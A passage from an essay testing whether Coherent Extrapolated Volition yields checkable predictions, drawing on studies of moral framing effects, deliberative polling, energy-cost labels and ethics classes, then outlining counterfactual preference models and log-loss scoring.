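Nobody can run these procedures on people, but psychologists have tested whether the order of moral questions changes the answers. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* cites six papers from between 1996 and 2015 that report such effects. Most early research on moral intuitions used people with no philosophical training, so some philosophers replied that experts might do better. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, calls this the "expertise defense".

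Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that the order in which scenarios were presented affected professional philosophers' moral judgments about as much as those of two comparison groups. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they ran a larger experiment designed to give expertise and reflection a better chance of reducing this effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

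The participants read about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone saves the five by diverting the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the Push case, someone saves them by shoving a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. The Drop case replaces the shove with a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. Each participant rated Switch and one of the other two cases, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

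People who saw Switch first gave it an average of 3.2, and people who saw it second gave it 4.2. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average moved from slightly good to slightly bad. Ratings of Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. The order also changed whether people treated the two cases alike:

| Cases compared | Same rating for both, Switch first | Same rating for both, Switch second |
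|---|---|---|
| Switch and Push | 24% | 45% |
| Switch and Drop | 46% | 70% |

Philosophers were no more resistant to the effect of order than the others. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating in one order and 56% did in the other. Among the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The larger shift among the ethicists could be due to chance, but there was no sign that they shifted less. The order also affected philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion on these problems before the experiment.

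Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case instead of 49, but the order effects did not shrink. Wording also affected the answers. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people, and the choice is between saving 200 of them for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Across this and a similar scenario about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, compared with 32% when the same options were worded in terms of lives saved.

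The evidence is weaker for general principles, which are probably closer to what a long extrapolation would produce. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. In the 2015 study the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only 66 philosophers in the later study took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether the first result was a fluke.

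These experiments show that brief reflection, and even a career in philosophy, do not reliably remove the influence of order on judgements about particular cases. Participants spent only a minute or two on each case, without discussing it with anyone or returning to it a month later, so we can't tell from them how long the influence lasts. The results surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who were still inclined to think that enough expertise would make people harder to sway.

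Longer reflection could reduce the effect of order or entrench it. If Fred returns to both cases many times and gradually averages his reactions, the case he saw first will matter less and less, and the two orders will lead to the same view. But if his first reaction leads him to adopt a principle that shapes how he reacts to every later case, his views will behave more like the urn, and years of thought will make the difference permanent. To find out which happens, experimenters would have to randomise the order in which people study moral questions over months, and then measure whether the gap between the groups closes.

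### Disagreement within a person and between people

In *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of the proposal, Tomasik suggests that different extrapolations of the same person might disagree. He also suggests that every extrapolation of one person might give the same answer, while every extrapolation of another person gives a different one. He argues that there are astronomically many ways to extrapolate a given set of minds, because people have countless scattered intuitions and a procedure might happen to emphasise some more than others. He also points out that people who have thought long and hard about abortion still disagree, and he expects some such conflicts to survive any amount of reflection.

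A conflict between Fred and Steve would not make CEV untestable, because each man would still have a definite volition, and a claim about either could be true or false. But if different ways of extrapolating Fred's volition give different answers, there is no single claim about Fred to test, and whether he agrees with Steve depends on which extrapolation we use.

Agreement between people can hide this problem. Imagine that Fred, Steve and everyone else grow up farther together, as Yudkowsky requires, and that on half of the possible routes they all read a persuasive book early on. Everyone ends up wanting a world government on those routes and opposing one on the rest. Each run ends in complete agreement, but there is no answer to what humanity would want. An AI that simulated only one future would find unanimity and act on it. It would have to compare many futures to discover that the result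 depended on the book.

The rule for combining people's wishes can also change the outcome. Arbital discusses a parliament, an idea of Nick Bostrom's, in which representatives of different views negotiate. If the negotiations fail, one member chosen at random gets to decide everything. Thomas Cederborg noticed a serious flaw in this arrangement. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. If heaven is worth +1 to the other 99%, a failed negotiation is worth about

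0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

They would be slightly better off with nothing, so the 1% could demand almost everything in return for not creating hell. In a note added to the page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this justified rejecting the random choice as a starting point for negotiations. The flaw would remain however well the AI extrapolated each person.

### Acting only where extrapolations agree

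CEV's rule of acting only where wishes agree can also apply to different extrapolations of one person. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a person's volition should contain only what they want under nearly any reasonable extrapolation. He was almost certain that his own would include an end to involuntary human death, but less sure how far it would extend to simpler animals. Carlsmith grants that there may be such patterns, and doubts, for example, that any plausible version of himself would want to spend its life eating bricks.

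The best answer to path dependence is to define Fred's volition as the wants that appear in the results of every procedure in S, the set of acceptable procedures. But the answer then depends on what belongs in S. Adding a procedure can only remove wants from the list, so if S includes one that brainwashes people, hardly any may be left. If the designers drop every procedure whose results they dislike, agreement is guaranteed and therefore meaningless. They would have to choose S without looking at the results, which brings back Carlsmith's question of how to tell a good procedure from a bad one.

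Leaving a disputed matter alone can also favour one side. Tomasik wants to prevent the suffering of wild animals, while other people want nature to stay free of human interference. If their extrapolated wishes still conflict, an AI that does nothing gives the second group what it wants.

Another defence is that several end points may be good enough. A commenter on Tomasik's essay pointed out that CEV can leave some things unspecified without making its results completely arbitrary. If every likely result is far better than the future we would otherwise get, people might reasonably accept any of them. This defends CEV better as a target for an AI than as a model of what people value. But a model that permits several answers can still be testable if it lists them in advance and rules out plenty of others.

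Arbital also considers the case where the extrapolation finds no agreement anywhere, not even on a wish to avoid being killed by a machine that makes paperclips. It says that the designers have probably picked a silly way to construe volition and ought to think again. This is reasonable, but we have less basis for it than for replacing a thermometer that gives a different reading every few seconds. We blame the thermometer rather than conclude that the room has no temperature because many other instruments agree with one another about temperature, whereas nobody has a working instrument for extrapolated volition.

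If designers could use this reply without limit, it could protect CEV from any counterevidence, because they could count agreement as support for the theory and blame every disagreement on the latest procedure. Arbital recognises part of this danger. It warns that a project should not need a dozen attempts to define CEV, because the attempt that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were hidden. It also allows that if every reasonable-sounding version failed to agree, people might need a completely different idea of what it means to help someone. CEV's defenders therefore accept that something could count against it, but they have not said how many failures would be enough or which versions are reasonable.

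The paperclip example is too easy to be a test. People already agree that they do not want a machine to kill them, so a procedure that did no extrapolating would pass. A harder test would be whether procedures chosen beforehand all reach the same new answer to a question that people now disagree about, or that most people are expected to change their minds about.

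## Does the theory predict what people do when they learn a little more?

Experimenters can give several hundred people one fact, an article or a weekend of discussion, and record what those people choose afterwards. Even if CEV describes what people value, learning a little more need not move them part of the way towards what they would want under ideal conditions, and in some very simple cases it does not.

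### Two facts that pull in opposite directions

Suppose Fred can stay in his current flat (option A), which is worth 5 to him, or move to another (option B), which is worth 4 before he accounts for two unknowns. If a park is about to open across the road from B (X), B is worth 6 more. If a nightclub is about to open downstairs from B (Y), B is worth 6 less. Fred thinks X and Y are independent and gives each a 50% chance. In fact, both are true.

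| What Fred knows | Expected worth of B | Fred's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 4 + 3 − 3 = 4 | A |
| Only the park | 4 + 6 − 3 = 7 | B |
| Only the nightclub | 4 + 3 − 6 = 1 | A |
| Both facts | 4 + 6 − 6 = 4 | A |

When Fred hears about the park, he decides to move, and when he then hears about the nightclub, he decides to stay. He reasons correctly throughout. In the notation P(choice | i, c), the probability of B goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, although *i* only grows and *c* stays the same. Fred ends up with A whichever fact he hears first, so this is not path dependence either. Even if every extrapolation procedure gave the same answer about Fred, we could not predict from it what he would do after learning one more fact.

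A defender might reply that the example is contrived and that information usually helps. It does help Fred on average. If he finds out about the park before deciding, then half the time there is no park and he stays, for a value of 5. The other half of the time he moves and can expect 7. The average is 6, compared with 5 if he decides without finding out. More generally, the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice for someone who reasons perfectly and maximises expected value.

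But Fred can be better off on average without being any more likely to make his fully informed choice. Of the four equally likely combinations of park and nightclub, moving is better only when there is a park and no nightclub. If Fred knows about neither, he always stays, which is the fully informed choice in three cases out of four. If he knows only whether there is a park, he still makes that choice in three out of four, because he now correctly moves when there is only a park but mistakenly moves when there are both.

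A bigger sample would not solve the problem if everyone learned the same fact. A thousand people in Fred's position would all decide to move after hearing about the park, and the experimenters would find a large, statistically significant shift away from what these people would choose if fully informed.

A single fact can settle Fred's choice when nothing he might still learn could outweigh it. If the nightclub lowered B's value by only 4.5, B would be worth 5.5 with both facts known, and Fred would change his mind only once. Yudkowsky's story of the two boxes is similar, because once Fred knows where the diamond is, he is unlikely to learn anything else that would make him choose box A again. In most real choices, we don't know whether a later fact would change the person's mind again.

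### A weekend of deliberation

A deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study and discuss it. The organisers survey a random sample, bring those people together with balanced briefing papers and opposing experts, and then survey them again. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues analysed America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered American voters, and all but three stayed to the end. They spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. Before and after, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 people answered the same questions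 without attending.

Republicans and Democrats began far apart on 26 of the proposals. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34% over the weekend, while Democratic opposition rose from 58% to 75%. Both parties moved in the same direction, but Republicans moved further, so the gap between their average ratings narrowed. Republican support for protecting people whose parents brought them into the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. On the Green New Deal, a plan for public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap widened slightly, but no more than chance could explain. The control group's opinions hardly changed.

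*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the parties moved closer on 20 of the 26 proposals. The researchers surveyed the participants again ten months later and combined each person's answers to all 26 into a score from most liberal to most conservative. The scores had moved considerably back toward where they started. The remaining change appeared to vanish when the researchers allowed for changes in the control group.

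Voting was different. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, a year after the weekend, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among the participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to greater political engagement, which they think the weekend prompted. They did not repeat the policy questions in that survey, so we cannot compare people's votes with their policy views at the time. The weekend also may not have caused the whole gap, because people willing to give up a weekend for politics may have differed from the control group beforehand.

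Besides information, the weekend gave participants extra time to think, contact with people from the other party, and a reason to listen. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which organisers separated these factors and found little or no change of opinion among people who received only the information. A deliberative poll is therefore closer to a very small amount of "had grown up farther together" than to an increase in *i* alone.

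The weekend tested two opposite predictions. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarization", discussion pushes people towards extremes because they hear a lopsided set of arguments and want to fit in with the group. If it applied in Dallas, the parties should have moved apart. Fishkin and his co-authors expected them to move closer, because the organisers had balanced the arguments and kept everyone's final answers confidential.

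The later reversal is harder to interpret. The 2024 article treats it as unsurprising, because memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news sources. It argues that a public consultation needs only the opinions people hold while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable for a consultation, but it doesn't show which opinions are closer to what the participants would want after much longer reflection. They may have moved towards their volition in Dallas and away from it at home, or the unusual company in Dallas may have temporarily moved them away from it.

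### Estimating informed opinion without informing anyone

The political scientists Larry Bartels and Scott Althaus tried to estimate what Americans would choose if they knew more about politics, without teaching anyone anything. Bartels studied votes in presidential elections, and Althaus studied opinions on policy. They used ordinary surveys that record people's opinions, their circumstances (such as income, sex and race) and how much they know about politics. Each fitted a statistical model in which opinion depends on both knowledge and circumstances, and in which knowledge can affect, say, rich and poor people differently. They then raised everyone's knowledge to the top of the scale, kept their circumstances the same, and recalculated the votes or opinions.

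Suppose a survey asks about a new tariff and finds the following, where the numbers are invented:

| | Support among the less informed | Support among the well informed | Share who are well informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer half of the public | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| Richer half of the public | 40% | 30% | 40% |

Support for the tariff is 68% in the poorer half of the public and 36% in the richer half, or 52% overall. If everyone held the opinion of well-informed people with similar incomes, support would be 50% in the poorer half and 30% in the richer half. Overall support would fall to 40%, leaving a clear majority against the tariff.

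Bartels and Althaus both concluded that a better-informed public would sometimes choose differently. Their method is a working, though very modest, extrapolation procedure, since anyone with the survey data can calculate the answer. But it assumes that poorer people who learned about politics would come to think like the poorer people who already know about it. Those who already know about it may have become interested in politics *because* of their opinions, or their upbringing may have produced both the interest and the opinions. Controlling for more of people's circumstances reduces this problem but cannot rule it out.

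Nobody in the data learns anything, so we also can't measure whether a change lasts. The informed public is imaginary and never votes, so no election can confirm the 40% estimate. Researchers could check a similar estimate by making it from the first questionnaire of an experiment and comparing it with what participants say after they have learned something. The test would be fair only if the experiment changed participants' information and little else.

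### Telling shoppers what a light bulb costs

Experiments on shopping come closer to that. *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) studied how people choose between incandescent and compact fluorescent light bulbs. The fluorescent bulbs used a quarter of the electricity and lasted about eight times as long, but in 2010 Americans had them in only 28% of the household sockets that could take them. People may have disliked the light, or they may not have realised how much money they could save. If they didn't realise, they were making the same kind of mistake as Fred when he asked for the wrong box.

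The first experiment was online and had 1,533 participants from a panel designed to represent the American public. Each had $10 to spend and chose between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents at 15 combinations of prices. Most did this twice, with two screens of information in between. The researchers then carried out one of the choices at random and posted the bulbs, so people had a reason to choose what they wanted. The treatment group read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one. The control group read about the number of bulbs in American buildings and trends in sales.

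When the two packages cost the same, about 77% of the informed group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. On average, the information raised the extra amount people would pay for the fluorescent bulb by $2.30, although the saving was $40. Some of the informed group also read that fluorescent bulbs contain mercury and take time to warm up, and the effect on them was about the same. That makes it less likely that people were simply trying to please the researchers.

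The second experiment surveyed 1,087 shoppers in four large home-improvement stores in Boston, New York and Washington. Research assistants used a tablet to show a randomly chosen half of them what each type of bulb would cost to run, given how much they expected to use it. This had no detectable effect on the share who bought fluorescent bulbs. The best estimate was an increase of 0.4 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval of −5.0 to 5.8. An extra 20% discount raised the share by about 10 points, so some shoppers had not made up their minds beforehand.

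Allcott and Taubinsky suggest several reasons for the difference. The stores already displayed information about energy use, so the control group may have known as much as the treatment group. Shoppers also had hundreds of packages to look at and other errands to do, whereas the people online looked at two pictures and took a quiz. The samples and the presentation also differed. Whatever the explanation, a model of choice fitted only to the online results would have overestimated the effect in the stores. Both experiments measured only immediate effects, since people chose minutes after seeing the figures or on the same shopping trip.

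### An ethics class and what students ate

The missing information about bulbs was only about money, whereas *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) tested whether a moral argument could change what people buy. The study included 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Some discussion groups read an article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, and the others read one by Peter Singer about giving to charity instead of buying luxuries. Each group discussed its article for 50 minutes, and students could also watch a related video.

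The three authors disagreed about what would happen. Cokelet and Singer had taught the subject before and expected the students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because in earlier research he had found that philosophy professors condemned eating meat more often than other professors but reported eating it about as often.

The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards this fell to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the group that had studied charity, so Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong. Almost nobody seemed to have become a vegetarian, and the fall came from many students buying somewhat less meat. The researchers had too few receipts to trace the effect precisely over time, but they saw no sign of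 it fading and estimated that it lasted at least several weeks.

They also sent students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with a new vegan menu. The same share of voucher users in each group, 10%, bought a meal without meat or fish. But only about a third of the students used the voucher, so the result is too imprecise to rule out an effect nearly as large as the one in the receipts.

Students were not assigned to groups fully at random, especially in the second term. All the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians, and some told their students so. It is therefore hard to tell whether the argument, the video or the example of a likeable teacher made the difference.

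A later experiment makes it less likely that the result was a fluke. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 730 students in three classes read and discuss the same article, and showed half of them a video with footage from factory farms. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 51% to 42%. They also cite similar results from Jalil and colleagues, but all three studies used university students in southern California.

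In the first experiment, the students' opinions changed too. In the anonymous questionnaire, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. But students' opinions predicted their purchases poorly. The correlation between agreeing with that statement and buying meat afterwards was only −0.13, so differences in opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how often students bought meat. Even a stated plan to avoid factory-farmed meat accounted for only about 5%.

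The study is difficult to use as evidence about idealised preferences because a student may think that eating meat is wrong and buy a burger anyway. Yudkowsky's clause "were more the people we wished we were" suggests giving more weight to the opinion if the student wishes to live up to it. Someone who thinks that purchases reveal what people care about would give more weight to the purchase. Opinions and purchases can change by different amounts, so anyone forecasting "what students want" has to specify which one they mean.

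### Attention and motive

People may retain little of what they have just read, as the online light-bulb experiment shows. The information screen ended with a quiz question about the total saving, which was $40. On the first attempt, 64% of people got it right. The researchers prompted the others to try again and then told them the answer, and by the end 89% had typed it in. Later in the session, the researchers asked how much a fluorescent bulb would save in electricity alone. Only about 30% of the treatment group gave a figure between $36 and $40, the range counted as correct. The information had raised those people's willingness to pay by about a third more than it had for the whole group on average.

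The *i* in P(choice | i, c) therefore has to stand for what people take in, and this depends on *c*. Limited attention can also reproduce the problem of the two flats even when Fred has all the facts in front of him. Suppose he reads a letter that mentions both the park and the nightclub, and he notices each with probability *q*, independently of the other. He decides to move only if he notices the park and misses the nightclub, so

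P(B) = q(1 − q).

If *q* is 0.2, Fred moves 16% of the time. If he becomes more attentive and *q* rises to 0.5, he moves 25% of the time, although he would never move if he were perfectly attentive. Further increases in attention bring him closer to his ideal choice, and at a *q* of 0.9 he moves 9% of the time. Slightly relaxing Fred's cognitive limits can therefore lead him away from his ideal choice, just as giving him a little more information can.

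Allcott and Taubinsky list several obstacles that clear information might remove. Shoppers may be wrong about running costs, overlook them, find them too much trouble to look up, or have only a vague sense of them unless they think carefully. But shoppers may also give too little weight to savings that arrive a few cents at a time, and they might still do so after seeing the total. Predicting a label's effect requires knowing which of these obstacles shoppers face.

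People's motives also affect how they respond to new information. Fishkin and colleagues use the psychologist Ziva Kunda's distinction between reasoning towards a conclusion one already favours and reasoning to be accurate. They cite research by Taber and Lodge in which political partisans argued against evidence for the other side and uncritically accepted evidence for their own. If Fred had set his heart on the new flat, he might believe the news about the park at once, dismiss the nightclub as a rumour, and so choose B after hearing both facts. If he expected to have to justify the decision to his family, he might check the rumour and choose A.

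According to Kunda, people try harder to be accurate when they expect others to evaluate their judgement, when they have to justify it or make it public, or when it will affect someone's life. Organisers of deliberative polls try to create some of these conditions, which may be one reason discussion changes opinions that a leaflet doesn't change.

Motivated reasoning might also explain an odd result from the Riverside questionnaire. Students who had read Singer's argument against spending on luxuries were *less* inclined to say they planned to avoid such spending than students who had read about meat. Their average answer was −0.33 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 0.04 for the students who had read about meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the students may have reacted against the criticism of their habits. But they may also have learned something relevant from the argument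 about what giving up luxuries would involve, since Singer counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury.

Yudkowsky considers a stubborn Fred, who refuses even to discuss whether the diamond might be in box B but would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition on the problem "muddled", but that label gives no probability that Fred will change his mind when a friend tells him about box B.

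### Predictions that need a linking assumption

A *linking assumption* connects what a person would want under ideal conditions with what they will do under conditions that experimenters can create. Without one, a defender of CEV can explain almost any result:

| Result | Why a defender might have predicted it | What the defender could have said about the opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats moved closer over a weekend | Much of their disagreement came from ignorance and from living apart | Three days is too short, and Yudkowsky never promised that people would agree |
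| Their policy views later drifted back | They forgot what they had learned | They had come closer to their volition and stayed there |
| People online wanted fluorescent bulbs more after seeing the costs | They had wanted cheap light all along | They had other good reasons to prefer the old bulbs |
| Students bought less meat after the class | They already disliked cruelty and now saw that they were paying for it | Their volition was against meat, but people do not always act on their volition |
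| Bartels and Althaus estimated that an informed public would sometimes choose differently | Ignorance hides what people want | A little political knowledge is too small a change to matter |

Each of these explanations could be true. But if defenders of CEV can choose an explanation after seeing the result, they don't risk being proved wrong, and the opposite results wouldn't have counted against CEV either. The light bulb research did find opposite results, and CEV is compatible with both. Information changed people's choices online but had no detectable effect in the stores.

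To make a prediction, a defender of CEV has to state the linking assumption first. One candidate is that every true fact a person learns brings their choice closer to their idealised preference. The example of the two flats refutes this without any experiment, along with the weaker claim that learning a fact always makes the fully informed choice more likely on average. Good's theorem supports a claim about expected benefit, but it applies only to perfect reasoners and does not depend on CEV.

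Yudkowsky's idea of short distance suggests a better test. A researcher could explain a supposed short-distance wish to Fred and see whether he readily agrees. If he doesn't, however, the definition implies only that the wish wasn't at short distance. The test is fair if an AI must predict beforehand which wishes Fred will accept, because we can then count its mistakes. But this measures how well the AI predicts Fred's response to an explanation, given his ordinary memory and patience. The AI could pass with a hopeless theory of what Fred would want after fifty years of growth, or fail with a perfect one.

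Allcott and Taubinsky explicitly assume that the information was a "pure nudge", meaning that it fully informed everyone who had been uninformed, drew their full attention to energy costs and had no other effect. If so, the choices people made afterwards show what they would want if they were informed and attentive to energy costs. On this assumption, the best subsidy for a fluorescent bulb was about $3, and banning incandescent bulbs would leave consumers worse off by $0.44 per package, because many people still strongly preferred incandescents.

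The researchers call this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach, and they tried others. A surprising number of informed people were almost indifferent between the two kinds of bulb, despite the $40 saving. In a rough calculation, the researchers supposed that these people had a further bias that the information had not removed. The best subsidy then rose to $8, and a ban made consumers *better* off by $1.22 per package. Both calculations use the same people's choices, but they differ in whether they assume that informed choices show what is good for people. Repeating the experiment with more people would not settle which assumption is right.

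*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* relies on a linking assumption too. The researchers chose meat partly because most philosophers who write about the subject agree that it would be better to eat less factory-farmed meat. They reasoned that good reflection should therefore lead students to eat less of it, if it had any effect. Because of that last condition, finding no effect would not have counted against the assumption. The researchers' separate forecasts about meat purchases didn't include that condition, so Schwitzgebel's could fail.

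A defender can fairly say that every scientific theory needs extra assumptions before it predicts anything. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's law of gravity. They kept the law and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. CEV's defenders might ask to keep their theory in the same way when people do not behave as expected.

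But the astronomers could check their extra assumption separately, and in 1846 they pointed a telescope at the right part of the sky and found Neptune. They also needed Newton's law to calculate where to look. We don't need CEV to make the forecast in the light-bulb experiment. If we assume that people care about money and read with some attention, we can predict that they will pay more for a bulb after learning that it saves them money. Adding a claim about what they would want if they knew everything and had grown up farther together doesn't change the forecast. Whether the forecast succeeds or fails, the result is therefore evidence about the assumptions about money and attention, not about CEV.

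The defender can instead refuse to supply a linking assumption, which fits what Yudkowsky wrote, since he never offered volition as a forecast of decisions. Premise 2 of the objection is then true only in the sense that CEV predicts nothing about how people respond to small gains in information, and none of these experiments shows that CEV is wrong. But the defender then can't use the favourable results either. The narrowing of party differences in Dallas would not be evidence that humanity's extrapolated wishes agree, nor would the fall in meat purchases at Riverside be evidence that those wishes are kinder to animals than people's present ones.

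## What are counterfactual models of preference, and how well do they predict?

Counterfactual models of preference are the proposed replacement for CEV in premise 3 of the objection. They are counterfactual because the *i* in P(choice | i, c) can include things the person has not learned yet. Such a model might forecast whether Fred would change his electricity supplier next month if he got a letter about the price. It does not address what he would want after fifty years of growing up, so it needs no assumption linking an ideal to what people do.

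Each hypothesis combines wants, beliefs, a discount rate, a degree of foresight and a level of random error, and it gains probability if it makes the observed route likely. Beth may have taken the long way to avoid the temptation of doughnuts, or to reach a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed. These explanations lead to different predictions about what she would do with new information. If someone told her beforehand that the noodle shop was closed, she would still take the long way to avoid doughnuts, but she would have no reason to take it for noodles.

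In one test, the model received three walks by the same imaginary person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. It gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, while a model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. The researchers showed the same walks to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the café. The 95% confidence interval was plus or minus 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Because the walker was imaginary, there were no real preferences to check the model or the judges against. Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find a better standard than other people's guesses.

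After three quarters of a game, the program's best guess about the player's goal was correct 79% of the time in the gem puzzle, compared with 33% for a random guess. In a puzzle with five possible words to build from lettered blocks, it was correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. These are small pilot samples, and the researchers gave the program a short list of possible goals. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that people's goals outside such puzzles are endless.

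Because *c* is an explicit part of the model, we could increase the planning budget and forecast what someone who wants the blue gem would do with more thought. This is a tiny, computable version of CEV's "thought faster". Experimenters could test the forecast by giving players more time.

### Training a language model on experiments

Evans and Tan both had to decide in advance what kinds of mistake people make.

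The two teams compared different statistics, so Centaur may resemble people in its total reward and general style of exploration but not in how they respond to the number of turns left.

This matters for forecasts about new information, because the interesting choices are those where people change their behaviour. If only 5% of people do so after reading a letter, a model can score well on the whole group without predicting who will change or explaining why.

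Each choice was independent of the last, and participants weren't told whether they had chosen well. The task also closely resembled one in Centaur's training data. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants when experiments move away from tasks like those in the training data, or when the rival theories make similar predictions. The theory that predicted people well here was a short program with stated rules, which anyone can run on a new pair of products without Centaur.

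Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. If people give the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, and their twins match them 68% of the time, relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. The project's data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much of the survey the interviews had already covered.

The second project, Twin-2K-500, used more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, on topics including personality, abilities and finances, to build a "digital twin" that simulates each person. The twins' average accuracy on held-out questions was 72%, which is 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. But the twins reproduced only about half of the effects that experiments had on the people themselves, and predicting such effects is closer to what a counterfactual model has to do.

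### Building a model

Suppose a city is thinking of writing to households that could save $120 a year by switching to a cheaper electricity supplier, and wants to know how many would switch. It first lists the options, which are to stay or switch within a month. A household that means to switch but never does counts as staying.

The city then specifies the information and the cognitive limits. The information is the exact wording of the letter, because "you could save $120" and "you are losing $120" may have different effects. The main cognitive limit here is attention, so let *q* be the probability that a household takes in the figure when it gets the letter.

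The model also needs a rule that connects what people want with what they do. A common one is the *softmax* rule, under which people usually choose the option worth more to them but sometimes don't. If switching is worth *v* more than staying, after subtracting the bother of the paperwork, then

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αv)).

When α is 0, the choice is a coin toss. As α grows, people take the better option more and more reliably.

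Next, the city fits the model to choices it has already observed. Imagine an earlier trial in which it sent some households no letter and others a letter about savings of $60 or $200. Fitting means finding the values of α, *q* and the cost of the paperwork that make the recorded choices most probable. It helps to ask some households whether they remember the figure, because inattention and a hatred of paperwork can both explain why few people switch. Suppose the fitted model gives a 70% chance of switching to a household that takes in a saving of $120 and a 10% chance to one that misses it, and that *q* is 0.75. Then

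P(switch | letter) = 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.55.

Finally, the city sends the new letter to 100 households and compares their choices with the forecast. These choices are held out, meaning the city did not use them to fit the model. Researchers often hold out only people, by fitting a model to most participants in an experiment and testing it on the rest. Here the city also holds out the information, because no household in the trial read about a saving of $120. This makes the test harder and a closer match to premise 3.

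Nobody can observe what a household that got the letter would have done without it. When letters are assigned at random, the households without one show what the others would have done on average. But a model can forecast a group's behavior correctly and still be wrong about which households the letter persuaded.

### Scoring the forecasts

A standard score for such forecasts is the *log loss*. For each person, we take the probability the model gave to what that person actually did, and calculate minus its natural logarithm. The loss is 0 if the model was certain and right, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. If 60 of the 100 households switch, the average loss of the 0.55 forecast is

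−(0.6 × ln 0.55 + 0.4 × ln 0.45) ≈ 0.68.

Other forecasts for the same households would score as follows:

| Probability given to switching | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.99 for everyone | 1.85 |
| 0.50 for everyone (a coin toss) | 0.69 |
| 0.55 for everyone | 0.68 |
| 0.60 for everyone | 0.67 |
| 0.90 for 50 households, of which 45 switch, and 0.30 for the other 50, of which 15 switch | 0.47 |

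The forecast of 0.99 is one way to turn CEV into a prediction. It assumes that nearly everyone would want cheaper electricity on reflection, and that the letter is enough to make them act on it. Almost all of its loss comes from the 40 households that stay, each of which adds 4.6 to the total. CEV's defenders would rightly reject this reading, since Yudkowsky did not offer volition as a forecast of decisions. The bad score is evidence against the assumption about the letter, but it does not test CEV itself.

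The 0.55 model barely beats the coin. It scores better whenever at least 53 households switch, which would happen in about 31% of experiments even if every household tossed a coin. Forecasting 0.60 for every household, which is exactly right for the group, scores only slightly better than forecasting 0.55. To do much better, a model has to distinguish between households, as the one in the last row does.

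If we counted correct guesses instead, we would miss most of these differences. The forecasts of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.99 all make "switch" the best guess for every household, so all three would be right 60% of the time.

### Asking one brief question

Stuart Armstrong proposed a cautious way to find out what people would think about things they have not considered. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he points out that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone busy explaining an idea is not thinking about music, but could immediately say what music they like if a friend asked. Armstrong calls a possible short intervention, such as the friend's question, a *hypothetical*. It could also be an email or something on a television in the background, as long as it would make the person judge one situation better than another, even if only silently.

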